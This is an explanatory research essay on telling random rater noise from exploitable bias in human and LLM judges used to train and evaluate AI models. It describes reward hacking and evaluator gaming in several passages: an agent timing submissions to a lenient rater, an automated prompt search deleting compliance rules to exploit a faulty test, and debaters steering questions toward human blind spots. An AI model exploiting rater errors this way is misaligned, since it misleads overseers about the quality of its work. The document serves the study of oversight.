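# Telling random inconsistency from exploitable bias in raters' verdicts

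## What are occasion noise and bias in a rater's verdicts?

AI developers use raters' verdicts to compare and train models. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, judges answers by giving a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two answers. Raters are inconsistent, partly at random and partly in ways that depend on features of an answer, such as its length, that may have nothing to do with its quality.

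Suppose one person scores the same AI answer out of 10 on three different days and gives it 6, 8 and 7. On the same days the person also scores a longer version of the answer, of equal merit, and gives it 7, 9 and 8. The wandering between 6 and 8 is occasion noise: random variation in one rater's verdicts on the same item in the same presentation. Presentation here covers wording, order, length, layout and anything else that can change while the merits stay the same. The extra point for the longer version is a directional shift, which means a change in the expected verdict, in a consistent direction, caused by a feature of the presentation. The expected verdict is the average the rater would give over many occasions, here about 7 for the short version and 8 for the long one. (Real shifts are rarely this regular, and three days would be far too few to establish one.)

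Occasion noise can be much larger than a point or two. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI conversations, for cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange more than once. One person had scored a bare "Hello" and the model's stock greeting at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. This is one of 44 cases that the researchers picked because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so it illustrates how much a rater's scores can vary but not how often they vary that much.

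### Bias and noise in one rater's scores

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from its introduction, compare judgment to target shooting. A team whose shots cluster tightly below and to the left of the bullseye is biased. A team whose shots land all over the target, roughly centered on the bullseye, is noisy. In a rater's verdicts, bias is the average error that remains after random variation has averaged away, and noise is the scatter around that average. Kahneman, speaking to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, called the identity that joins them trivial but extremely important:

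mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared distances between the verdicts and the true value. Suppose, for the arithmetic, that the answer in the example deserves a 6. The scores of 6, 8 and 7 are then off by 0, 2 and 1. The squares of these errors are 0, 4 and 1, and their mean is about 1.67. The average error is 1, so bias² is 1. The scores differ from their own mean of 7 by −1, +1 and 0, so noise² is 2/3. Bias² and noise² add up to the same 1.67. For the longer version, the errors are 1, 3 and 2, and the mean squared error rises to about 4.67. The extra length raised bias² to 4 but left noise² at 2/3.

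Because both terms enter as squares, a given amount of either does the same damage to accuracy. Slides from the US National Academies set a bias of 3.16 with no noise beside a noise of 3.16 with no bias, and the mean squared error is about 10 in both cases. (Whether a system in training could exploit both equally well is a separate question.)

Kahneman pointed out to Nesterak that "bias" also names a psychological mechanism that pushes a person's judgments one way. The identity concerns only the average error, so a rater with two such mechanisms pulling in opposite directions could have an average error of zero. A more awkward problem for people who rate AI outputs is that the identity may not apply to some of their judgments. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Improving human decision-making by reducing bias and noise*, a review of the book, quotes its warning that the identity does not apply to evaluative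 judgments, since error presupposes a true value. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, give criminal sentencing as an example of an evaluative judgment, because the judge is not predicting anything that could later turn out true or false. Raters of AI outputs judge many questions that have a true answer, such as whether a proof is valid, and many that may not, such as whether a letter of condolence is warm enough.

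### Noise across several raters

Rating projects usually employ many people, which adds further sources of variation. System noise is the total variability in verdicts on the same item. One part of it is level noise, the differences between raters in average severity. Another is stable pattern noise, the lasting differences between raters in how they respond to particular items. Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the book *Noise* describes a judge who is generally harsh but more lenient about certain offenses. In a medical example of stable pattern noise from Dlugos and colleagues, a doctor who once missed a serious diagnosis in a farmer now sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram. If the same doctor waves a patient through because the clinic is running late, that is occasion noise.

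The squares of the three parts add up:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Some accounts have only two terms on the right side of the equation. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to radiation oncology, gives level noise² plus pattern noise² and counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise. The three-term version splits pattern noise into a lasting part and a passing one.

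A small invented case shows the sum at work. Two raters score two answers on two days.

| | Answer 1, day 1 | Answer 1, day 2 | Answer 2, day 1 | Answer 2, day 2 | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 8 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Rater B | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4.5 |

- **Level noise.** The overall mean is 5.5, and each rater's mean lies 1 point from it. Level noise² is 1.
- **Stable pattern noise.** Answer 1 averages 6 across both raters. Rater A is a point more generous than average, so severity alone predicts a 7 from A, but A's two scores average 9. The gap is 2 points, and it is 2 points in size for each combination of rater and answer. Stable pattern noise² is 4.
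- **Occasion noise.** Every single score lies 1 point from that rater's own average for that answer. Occasion noise² is 1.

The total should be 6. Checking directly, the four scores for answer 1 have a variance of 10 around their mean, and the four scores for answer 2 have a variance of 2. The average is 6. (With real data, statisticians have to estimate these variance components and correct for small samples.)

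Not all of this variability is a defect. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise means *unwanted* variability, and that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical. If rater A likes terse answers and rater B likes friendly ones, their disagreement counts as stable pattern noise in the sum above, but it may also accurately reflect their tastes. Occasion noise is harder to defend this way.

### Noise audits and test-retest studies

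Researchers measure these quantities with two kinds of study that are easy to confuse. In a noise audit, an organization gives the same realistic cases to many people who do the same job and looks at the spread of their independent answers. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) describes an audit that two of the people who wrote *Noise* ran at an insurance company. The median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between claims adjusters valuing the same claim. In a survey of 828 executives from various industries, the median estimate of how much expert judgments would vary was 10%.

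A test-retest study gives the same person the same case twice. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 fingerprint examiners 25 pairs of prints each that they had already compared about seven months earlier, without telling them. The examiners repeated 90.0% of their decisions on pairs from the same finger and 85.9% on pairs from different fingers. Ulery and colleagues call this repeatability, and they call agreement between different examiners reproducibility. Because they knew which prints matched, they could also check whether errors recurred. None of the four false matches did, but 30% of the wrongly rejected matches did. A lasting tendency would produce repeated errors, but an examiner can also get a hard pair wrong twice by chance.

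An audit that shows each case once to many raters measures disagreement between people. Occasion noise contributes to that disagreement, but the audit cannot measure it separately. In the table above, the first day's scores alone give a system noise² of 2, of which level noise accounts for 1, leaving a remainder of 1. The second day's scores alone give a system noise² of 10, with level noise again at 1 and a remainder of 9. Each remainder combines stable pattern noise with occasion noise, and separating them requires the same raters to judge the same cases again.

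In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) ran such an audit on questions used to test AI models. Noise in the human labels changed ChatGPT's estimated score by more than 4 percent, and in some cases that of humans by almost 10. Each annotator labeled each question at most once, so the audit could not separate occasion noise from the rest of the residual. Their pattern-noise figures also do not fit the identity above. The original formula for pattern noise uses the spread of the questions' average labels, which is about 0.49 even if every annotator agrees on which 60 of 100 sentences are plausible. Kejriwal and colleagues noticed this and proposed a replacement that falls to zero under full agreement, but it would also fall to zero if every question divided the annotators equally.

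### Flip rate, self-agreement and chance

For a yes-or-no verdict or a choice between two answers, the simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of repeated items on which a rater's verdict changes. Self-agreement is one minus the flip rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart and with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, so self-agreement was 68.0% and the flip rate was 32.0%. Self-agreement was 73.9% when the person had first called one answer *much* better, and 58.6% when they had called it only *slightly* better.

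Flip rates depend on the rater's threshold for approval as well as on how noisy the rater is. If the rater from the opening example approves any answer that scores 7 or more, the scores of 6, 8 and 7 become no, yes and yes. If the threshold is 5, all three become yes, and the verdicts no longer show the noise in the scores. Ulery and colleagues suspected something like this in their data, where much of the variability seemed to come from forcing borderline cases into categories.

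Some self-agreement also happens by chance. A rater who approves answers at random, with probability p, will give the same verdict twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% at p = 0.5 and 82% at p = 0.9. The statistic kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Observed self-agreement of 85% gives a kappa of 0.70 for a rater who approves half of all answers, but only about 0.17 for one who approves 90%. Ulery and colleagues still preferred the raw percentage for their main results, because any correction for chance requires an assumption about how the random part of a decision works.

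Scores on a scale need a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-step change counts four times as much as a one-step change. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person re-rated a set of images after six months, and the two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.54. Most changed scores moved to a neighboring score.

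### From verdicts to a reward model

Raters' verdicts affect many more answers than the raters see, because developers use the verdicts to train a reward model, which predicts verdicts and is then used in place of the rater. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one part of a longer training process. Raters typically compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model assigns each answer a number R. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives the standard assumption that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ is a curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices.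 The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If raters chose the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, a reward model that fitted their choices well would give the longer one about an extra point, and would keep doing so for answers no rater had read.

### Bias without a right answer

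Having a rater judge the same items again measures noise but not bias. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at the back of a shooting target, where an observer can see which teams scattered their shots but not which of two tight clusters was nearer the bullseye. A rater who always repeats the same verdicts may still be wrong about all of them. Adding more raters does not solve this problem. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who agree closely may simply have converged on the same surface cues.

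The opening example has this gap. If the answer deserves a 6, the rater's bias is +1 for the short version and +2 for the long one. If it deserves a 7, the biases are 0 and +1. If it deserves an 8, they are -1 and 0. The six recorded scores fit all three cases equally well, and in each case the bias is one point higher for the long version. To interpret that difference, an experimenter needs to know only that both versions deserve the same score.

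A raw preference for longer answers is not by itself evidence of a directional shift. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges (language models acting as raters) picked the longer of two summaries in about 74% of decided pairs, but the summaries came from different models and the longer ones may have been better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, using 50 pairs in which the longer answer added detail to the shorter one but no new facts. One judge, Claude, slightly preferred the shorter answer in those pairs. In a companion test where the longer answer was more complete, Claude chose the longer answer 96% of the time.

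A single large swing in a rater's scores doesn't establish bias. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a reactor and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently, and they attributed the difference to wording. They may be right, but the rater scored each wording only once, and the "Hello" ratings moved by 90 points with no change of wording.

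Even a clean comparison misses bias that affects both versions equally. If a rater overrates both by two points, say because both sound equally confident, their scores won't differ.

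## When can an optimizer exploit an error in judgment?

An optimizer is any process that selects or trains outputs to receive better verdicts. It could be an algorithm that updates a language model thousands of times, or a person who drafts ten answers and submits the one the rater will probably like best. Whether an optimizer can profit from a rater's error depends less on the size of the error than on what causes it. It helps to write a verdict as a sum:

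verdict = f(item, presentation, state) + remainder

Here f is the expected verdict on that item, in that presentation, from a rater in that state, where "state" includes factors such as fatigue, mood and the time of day. For a yes-or-no verdict, f is the probability of a yes. The remainder is the difference between the actual verdict and f, and it averages zero for every combination of item, presentation and state. The occasion noise that a test-retest study measures includes both the remainder and the effect of any change in the rater's state between the two occasions, so part of it has a cause that somebody could learn about.

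An optimizer can exploit an error if some feature moves f away from what the item deserves, the effect recurs on new occasions, and the optimizer can find and trigger that feature. Such an error is an exploitable bias when the feature is part of how the item is presented. The same conditions determine whether an optimizer can exploit an error that depends on the hour of the review or the kind of question the rater has to answer.

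### Five raters

Take a rater who ignores the answers and tosses a coin. These verdicts are useless, and yet f is 50% for every answer, so no change to an answer can improve its chances. Training on them would push a model in no consistent direction. (An optimizer that may resubmit an answer until the coin lands heads will get it through, but it could have got any other answer through the same way.)

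A rater who takes two points off every answer is biased, and the bias adds 4 to the mean squared error. But the penalty cancels when two answers are compared, so the ranking stays the same. An optimizer can't exploit this harshness unless it can choose the rater and send its answers to someone more lenient.

The rater who is lenient after lunch is a less obvious case. Suppose this rater approves 60% of answers of a certain quality in the morning and 80% in the afternoon. If answers arrive at times unrelated to their content, half in each period, each has a 70% chance of approval and the effect of lunch is part of the noise. But an AI agent that can choose when to submit its work to the same rater can get 80% approval without improving anything. A model can also benefit by accident. If a developer happens to have model A's answers rated in the morning and model B's in the afternoon, B will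 look better, but the advantage will disappear when the schedule changes.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) adds the rater's state to the standard formula for comparisons. A rater in state s prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(R(a|s) − R(b|s)), where R is the reward, and the reward model learns from the average of these probabilities over all the states the raters were in. If the states vary independently and center on a stable preference, their effects act like extra noise and shrink as the data grow. If raters spend much of a project in a shifted state, such as sustained stress, the shift can survive averaging. For this to happen, the state must change the rater's *relative* liking for the two answers, since plain leniency adds the same amount to both rewards and drops out of the formula. The paper presents this account as a hypothesis,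 with a plan for testing it.

A panel whose members all favor longer answers meets every condition. Length changes f, the preference persists over time, and any language model can write longer answers. Adding members makes the problem worse. If each rater picks the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three picks it 82% of the time and a majority of nine 93%. Pooling makes the panel's verdicts less random, so the longer answer wins more reliably.

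The last rater is always wrong about one rare kind of question, say one in a thousand, and right about everything else, for an overall accuracy of 99.9%. If users choose the questions, an optimizer can exploit this error on at most one question in a thousand. If the optimizer chooses them, or can steer an argument until it depends on a question of that kind, the rater could be wrong every time.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a narrow fault of this sort in a real system. A bug had inverted a label in the test data, so an AI agent lost points for correctly flagging missing tax clauses. An automated search that was rewriting the agent's instructions to raise its score then deleted the tax-compliance rules. The paper's general lesson is that optimization exploits evaluator error instead of averaging it out. This is true of an error that recurs every time the search runs the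 test, as this one did, but not of the coin tosser's random errors.

### Random to whom?

In several of these cases, whether the error counts as random depends on what the optimizer knows and controls. An error that depends on how close it is to lunch is random to an optimizer that can neither observe nor choose the time of judging. A coin toss is random to nearly everyone, but if an LLM judge "tosses" with a random number generator, anyone who has the generator's seed and settings may be able to predict the result.

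Whether an optimizer can find an error also depends on its data and its ability. Almost every pair of answers differs in length, so each comparison adds evidence about a preference for length, but a thousand comparisons would contain only about one example of the rare question. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, an article about training strong models on labels from weaker supervisors, offers an analogy with typos in textbooks. A reader who can't model the process that introduces the typos may treat them as random and reproduce only their rate. A more capable reader might notice that most of them swap neighboring keys. Because a more capable reader could partly predict errors that seem random to another, one optimizer's failure to exploit a rater's errors is weak evidence that a stronger one would also fail.

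### Irving's model of human error

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, analyzes a formal version of the problem for AI debate. In a debate, two AI systems argue about a claim before a human judge, who ideally has to settle only the small questions on which the argument depends. Irving, who works on debate at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), considers systematic human error a weak point of the method.

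The model treats the human as a function H : X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. Asking a question means drawing one answer from the distribution that H assigns to it. The notation has no separate variable for the rater's state, so the effect of something like whether the rater has eaten lunch has to be included in either the question or the randomness of the answer.

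A procedure, M, would break a hard problem into small questions, put them to H and combine the answers. Running M in full is impractical, so the debate serves as a shortcut to its result. The shortcut's safety depends on the assumption that M, run in full with real, fallible people, would give a safe answer. That assumption has to cover two kinds of error.

M can deal with noise by sampling enough. If a person answers a question correctly 70% of the time, independently each time, the majority of 25 answers is correct about 98% of the time. If the person is correct only 30% of the time, that falls to about 2%, and asking again makes M more certain of the wrong answer. To avoid a systematic error, M has to ask *different* questions that test the same point without triggering the same error. Irving says this is a lot to ask of M.

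Irving therefore considers the weaker assumption that H is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from a distribution μ. Nobody needs to know which questions these are. In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. An extra rule lets Bob choose a classifier that flags at most an ε-fraction of μ. Whenever the debate reaches a flagged question, Bob can replace the human's answer with any answer, which allows for the worst possible arrangement of human mistakes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument for the statement that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

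### An error rate depends on who picks the questions

The rule is not useful until someone specifies μ, and Irving considers two candidates. One is a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive. The other is the distribution of questions that reach the human once the debaters have trained to play well. Irving warns that these could be very different, because the debaters might concentrate their questions on a strange region that makes up a tiny part of the natural distribution. For the last of the five raters, the natural error rate is 0.1%. If the debaters learn to steer half of all debates to the one rare kind of question, the error rate in the debates is 50%, even though the original assumption is still true.

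People have already done something like this without any training algorithm. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, describes experiments at OpenAI in which human debaters arguing dishonestly could win by using ambiguous language or by building arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

Even without an adversary, error rates vary a lot from one set of questions to another. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), human raters answered 3,957 questions with known answers, drawn from tasks relevant to AI oversight. Committees of three were right 62.5% of the time overall, about 76% of the time on questions that Anthropic's model Sonnet got right, and 36.7% of the time on questions it got wrong. The last figure matters most to anyone who relies on people to catch the model's mistakes. Other committees, which were shown a list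 of candidate answers from Sonnet, did about as well overall (61.7%) but were right only 20.6% of the time on the questions Sonnet got wrong. The difference barely appears in the overall rates. The comparison is observational, so the candidate answers may not be the whole cause.

The advantage of the second candidate for μ is that developers can determine it from the trained debaters' behavior, while they may not know the natural distribution. But they can't tell from a list of the questions that come up how many of them people answer correctly, and the list will change if the debaters keep training.

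In practice, Bob's classifier is also far too large to write down, because it has to rule on every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the argument starts. Anyone can then ask Cliff whether to reject a given question, and Cliff returns to the saved state after each reply, so his rulings can't shift to suit the argument. Sampling questions from μ confirms that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid that.

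### Can anyone measure ε?

The researcher Wei Dai raised two difficulties in a comment on the post. Irving had said that assumptions about people should be verifiable by experiment. Wei Dai pointed out that for many of the questions we would want to ask people, there is no source of true answers to compare theirs with, so it's hard to see how an experiment could verify ε.

The second difficulty was an analogy, though Wei Dai wasn't sure how relevant it was. In the analogy, the human is replaced by an oracle that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually halt, and the debate is about one program that Alice can't analyze herself. Bob may overwrite a small fraction of the oracle's answers, counted over all possible programs. The answers that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite all of them, and Alice has very little chance.

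Irving replied to the first point with two suggestions. More resources, such as larger teams with more expertise and more time, will sometimes produce more accurate answers. Comparing these with ordinary answers gives some information about ε if μ is known, though Irving concedes that knowing μ is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing."

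The first suggestion would detect errors that people stop making when they take more care. It would miss errors that the careful team shares with the ordinary rater, such as a long-standing blind spot of a whole profession. The second finds the largest error rate ε that the system can tolerate. It does not estimate how often people are wrong, so the true rate could be higher than ε.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a later theoretical paper, tries to make arguments less fragile by letting Bob win if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to single judgments. In one example, a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers in a field are sound and support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be bad, and Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one by checking a single paper at random. If Alice says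 that only 50 do, one bad paper would overturn the claim, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol rules out this second kind of argument. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which means it can query that judgment but assumes nothing about its structure.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, need only one AI system because they assume that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change. They measure this fraction over the questions the procedure asks. This avoids the problem in Wei Dai's analogy but requires people to be reliable on those questions. To make a task robust in this sense, they suggest rephrasing the question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Rephrasing could help if the error came from the wording. A majority vote would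 help with independent mistakes, but not with the panel that favors longer answers.

### Are raters' errors regular enough to learn?

Errors in human judgment matter more if they follow patterns that a machine can learn. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." A system that learns to predict their verdicts will do so better if it also learns these errors, and it will then correctly predict higher scores for outputs that trigger them. Yudkowsky argues that a system that learns more faithfully from feedback also learns the errors more faithfully, and that one that perfectly learned and maximized human ratings would kill the raters.

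The opposing case appears in *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia grants that systematic error in ratings could favor systems that game their training, but finds this hard to reconcile with experiments on label noise. A neural network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is at least slightly more common than each wrong one. She therefore asks why biased ratings should do more than slightly reduce performance.

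These results depend largely on the correct label being the most common one. If the twenty noisy labels accompanying each correct label are spread evenly over ten digits, each wrong digit gets about two labels and the right digit gets about three, so the right digit still wins the vote. A directional shift can break this condition. If most raters prefer the longer answer even when the shorter one is better, the most common label is wrong, and training on more data will reinforce the error. The digit experiments also measure performance on ordinary test images, without searching for images that the network or its labelers would get wrong. An optimizer working for approval carries out a search much like that.

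Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't follow automatically either. *and all the shoggoths merely players* discusses a distinction Paul Christiano drew in 2015 between two systems for labeling videos. One predicts what a human would say, so it might label a video "apple" because the video shows a text offering the human $100 to do so. The other maps descriptions to videos more directly, and the bribe would not affect it in the same way. The optimist's side says it is an empirical question about how machine learning generalizes which of the two a training process produces, and that arguments about *perfect* learning and maximizing don't settle it. According to *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels rewards it for copying the supervisor's errors, but a model that has already learned from large amounts of data may understand the real task well and may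 generalize from that.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, thinks that both kinds of error occur and that the theory needs to specify when each occurs. People make more mistakes when they are sick, tired, rushed or stressed, and some of these conditions produce mostly random errors. Manipulation, including flattery, can produce highly directed, predictable errors. That seems right, and it narrows what each side has to show. Even if most human errors are irregular, an optimizer can gain an advantage from one that it can describe and reproduce, such as a preference for length. Neither that preference nor the digit experiments can show how much harm it could do that way.

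### How UK AISI poses the problem

UK AISI's research agenda treats systematic human error as a design problem. It assumes that the model has more knowledge of the task than its raters, and that its outputs have a true quality that could in principle be known, even if nobody can see it right away. Developers align the model using the raters' verdicts. The goal is to design this process so that the model learns to produce outputs that are actually good, despite the raters' limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. UK AISI wants researchers to test ideas such as giving more weight to confident verdicts, pooling several raters' verdicts, letting raters confer first, allowing them more time, and giving them AI assistants. Pooling works best against errors that raters make independently. Weighting by confidence could backfire where raters are confidently wrong, and an optimizer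 would be rewarded for finding those cases.

UK AISI asks a similar question about the errors that remain in a model after training. If developers can bound how often these errors occur, how can they make sure that the seemingly random ones don't have correlations or structure that could subvert human intent once the model is in use? A low error rate is also not enough here if something can select the cases where the errors occur.

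In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AISI paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply the problem to AI agents that do safety research. Many of these agents' tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment of them is systematically flawed. They argue that because training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Review would have some of this effect even without training. If an agent makes equal numbers of two types of error, and reviewers catch nine in ten of the first type and one in ten of the second, 90% of the errors that get past review are of the second type. Training can strengthen the effect because the agent can learn to stop making the errors that reviewers penalize.

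Breaking a task into smaller questions, as debate does, may not be enough, because some of them will still require judgments on which experts disagree. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing protocols assume that one person can answer each question clearly and correctly. They consider the approach useful as long as the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original task, but say it is an open question how far this holds in safety research. UK AISI also notes that oversight protocols depend on stability, meaning that small changes in the inputs shouldn't drastically change the results. Since it may not be possible to prove that a protocol is stable, UK AISI proposes experiments with human participants to measure the effects of small perturbations.

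## How are repeated-item studies designed?

An experiment on small changes in presentation needs a baseline, because raters reverse some of their verdicts even when the item has not changed. To get one, an experimenter can show a rater each item twice. Some items return as exact repeats, and others return with one feature of the presentation changed, such as length. The experimenter decides at random which rater sees which item in which form.

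### The exact-repeat baseline

The smallest complete design has four raters and four answers, and each answer has a short and a long version of equal merit. Each cell shows which version the rater sees first, then which they see second.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | short, short | long, long | short, long | long, short |
| Rater B | long, short | short, short | long, long | short, long |
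| Rater C | short, long | long, short | short, short | long, long |
| Rater D | long, long | short, long | long, short | short, short |

Every rater and every answer goes through each of the four sequences once, so an unusually harsh rater or an unusually good answer affects all four alike. A real study would need many such blocks, with raters and answers randomly assigned to their places.

Suppose the raters reverse their verdicts on 20% of the exact repeats and on 28% of the repeated items whose length was changed. They would have reversed about 20% of the changed items anyway, so the change in length accounts for only about 8 percentage points of the 28%.

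The gap between the two flip rates understates the length effect, though. Suppose raters approve the short version 50% of the time and the long one 70% of the time, independently on each occasion. They will flip on 50% of the short repeats and 42% of the long ones, an average of 46%. When the length changes, they will flip on 50%. The longer version raises approval by 20 points, but changing the length raises the flip rate by only 4. In general, the increase in the flip rate equals the square of the difference in approval, here 0.2² = 0.04. So the experimenter also has to record which way each verdict changed.

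### Memory of the first answer

A rater who remembers the first verdict may repeat it, which inflates self-agreement. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, tested this with a web survey. After about 20 minutes and an average of 127 other questions, 60% of respondents could reproduce their answer to one of the first questions. Schwarz and colleagues estimated that 17% did so because of memory.

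The estimate uses a method from an older Dutch study by van Meurs and Saris. People who say they don't remember their answer can still reproduce it, because their opinion is stable or because they guess well. If people who say they do remember reproduce their answer more often, the difference is roughly the effect of memory. However, all of these respondents were trying to reproduce their earlier answers, so a rater who is judging an item afresh may rely on memory less.

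Memory distorts the results most when it affects exact repeats more than changed items. Suppose raters with no memory of the items would change their verdicts on 30% of both. If recognition lowers the rate to 20% for exact repeats but only to 28% for items shown in a new layout, the 8-point gap will look like an effect of layout.

### How long should the delay be?

Filler items between the two showings help reduce memory effects, and the kind of filler seems to matter. According to Schwarz and colleagues, van Meurs and Saris found that memory effects disappeared after 24 minutes when the questions in between were on similar topics, but only after 80 minutes when the topics were different. These estimates leave out people who had given extreme answers, which are easier to remember. In their own survey, Schwarz and colleagues found no decline in memory with longer intervals, and adding a one-minute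 grammar task to disrupt memory made no difference.

Longer gaps between repeats are safer because people are less likely to remember their earlier answers. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, asked members of a German panel to reproduce answers they had given four months earlier on 11-point scales. Some still remembered, but far fewer than in studies within a single survey, and those who couldn't remember were most often wrong by only one point. Schwarz and colleagues describe an experiment with health questionnaires that found no significant difference in reliability between gaps of two days and two weeks.

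Radiologists often read the same images under two conditions, so they have studied how well they remember them. In *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?* (2016), Evans, Marom and colleagues had radiologists memorize radiographs of bones and joints and then try to pick them out from new ones. They were right 72% of the time immediately afterwards and 50% of the time, which is chance, after an average of 50 days. Evans and colleagues concluded that the gap between readings need not exceed a month and a half. Variety within the set mattered more than expertise. In an immediate test, radiologists recognized 85% of a mixed set of everyday scenes but only 65% of chest radiographs, which look much alike.

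Many studies use shorter gaps than that. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, found a median gap of 14 days across 68 radiology experiments that memory could have affected. Brunyé, Konold and colleagues, in *Do physicians remember cases?*, waited between 9 and 39 months before showing 48 trainee pathologists five old cases and five new ones. Cases that were old for some trainees were new for others, so the difficulty of the cases couldn't explain a difference. The study did not detect that trainees were faster or more confident on the old cases, or that they found them easier.

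None of these experiments used long AI-written answers. Raters may remember a striking poem or an odd mistake for longer than a radiograph, and may forget one of twenty similar summaries within hours. In studies of language data, the interval between repeated ratings is often short or unknown. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) found only 56 papers in a large computational linguistics archive that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Fifteen gave too little information to determine the interval, and most of the others repeated items within the same session.

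Longer delays can also make inconsistency harder to interpret. Two papers reviewed by Abercrombie and colleagues compared intervals, one from a week to a month and the other from minutes to days, and in both, inconsistency grew with the delay. Fading memory would produce this pattern, but so would real changes in what the annotators thought. Two weeks with many similar items in between seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary rating work, if the experimenter checks whether raters recognized the repeats.

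For an LLM judge, the experimenter can start a new conversation with no trace of the first verdict. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) ran three families of language model ten times each in fresh sessions, while a human expert annotated the same Sumerian myths three times at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Because the human had months to change and the models' runs took place almost at once, Shvets treats human and model consistency as different kinds of reliability and compares their levels only qualitatively.

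### Raters who want to be consistent

Some people repeat an answer because they want to look consistent. Schwarz and colleagues cite research in which about half the subjects had a strong preference for consistency, and people with a stronger preference gave more stable answers to questionnaires. Repeated items therefore understate how noisy these raters' judgments are.

The simplest precaution is to hide the earlier answers, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did in its three-day retest. Survey researchers sometimes display a person's previous response instead, which can help with factual questions, such as those about employment. But Rettig and Struminskaya warn that people may accept the old response as a ready-made judgment, so that the survey misses real changes. In a study of occasion noise, this would hide the inconsistency the study is meant to measure.

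It also helps if raters don't know that items will return. They may notice anyway, so experimenters could usefully check how many did. Rating studies could borrow a procedure from *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*. Radiologists wrote reports on ten chest radiographs without knowing that a memory test would follow. At least a day later, they looked at twelve radiographs and said which patients they remembered. They didn't know how many of the twelve were repeats and couldn't see their earlier reports. A rating study would have to wait until after the second round of verdicts to ask which items raters remembered, since asking earlier would alert them. The experimenter could then compare the flip rates of recognized and unrecognized items, and check whether raters recognized exact repeats more often than changed ones.

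### Learning, fatigue and drift

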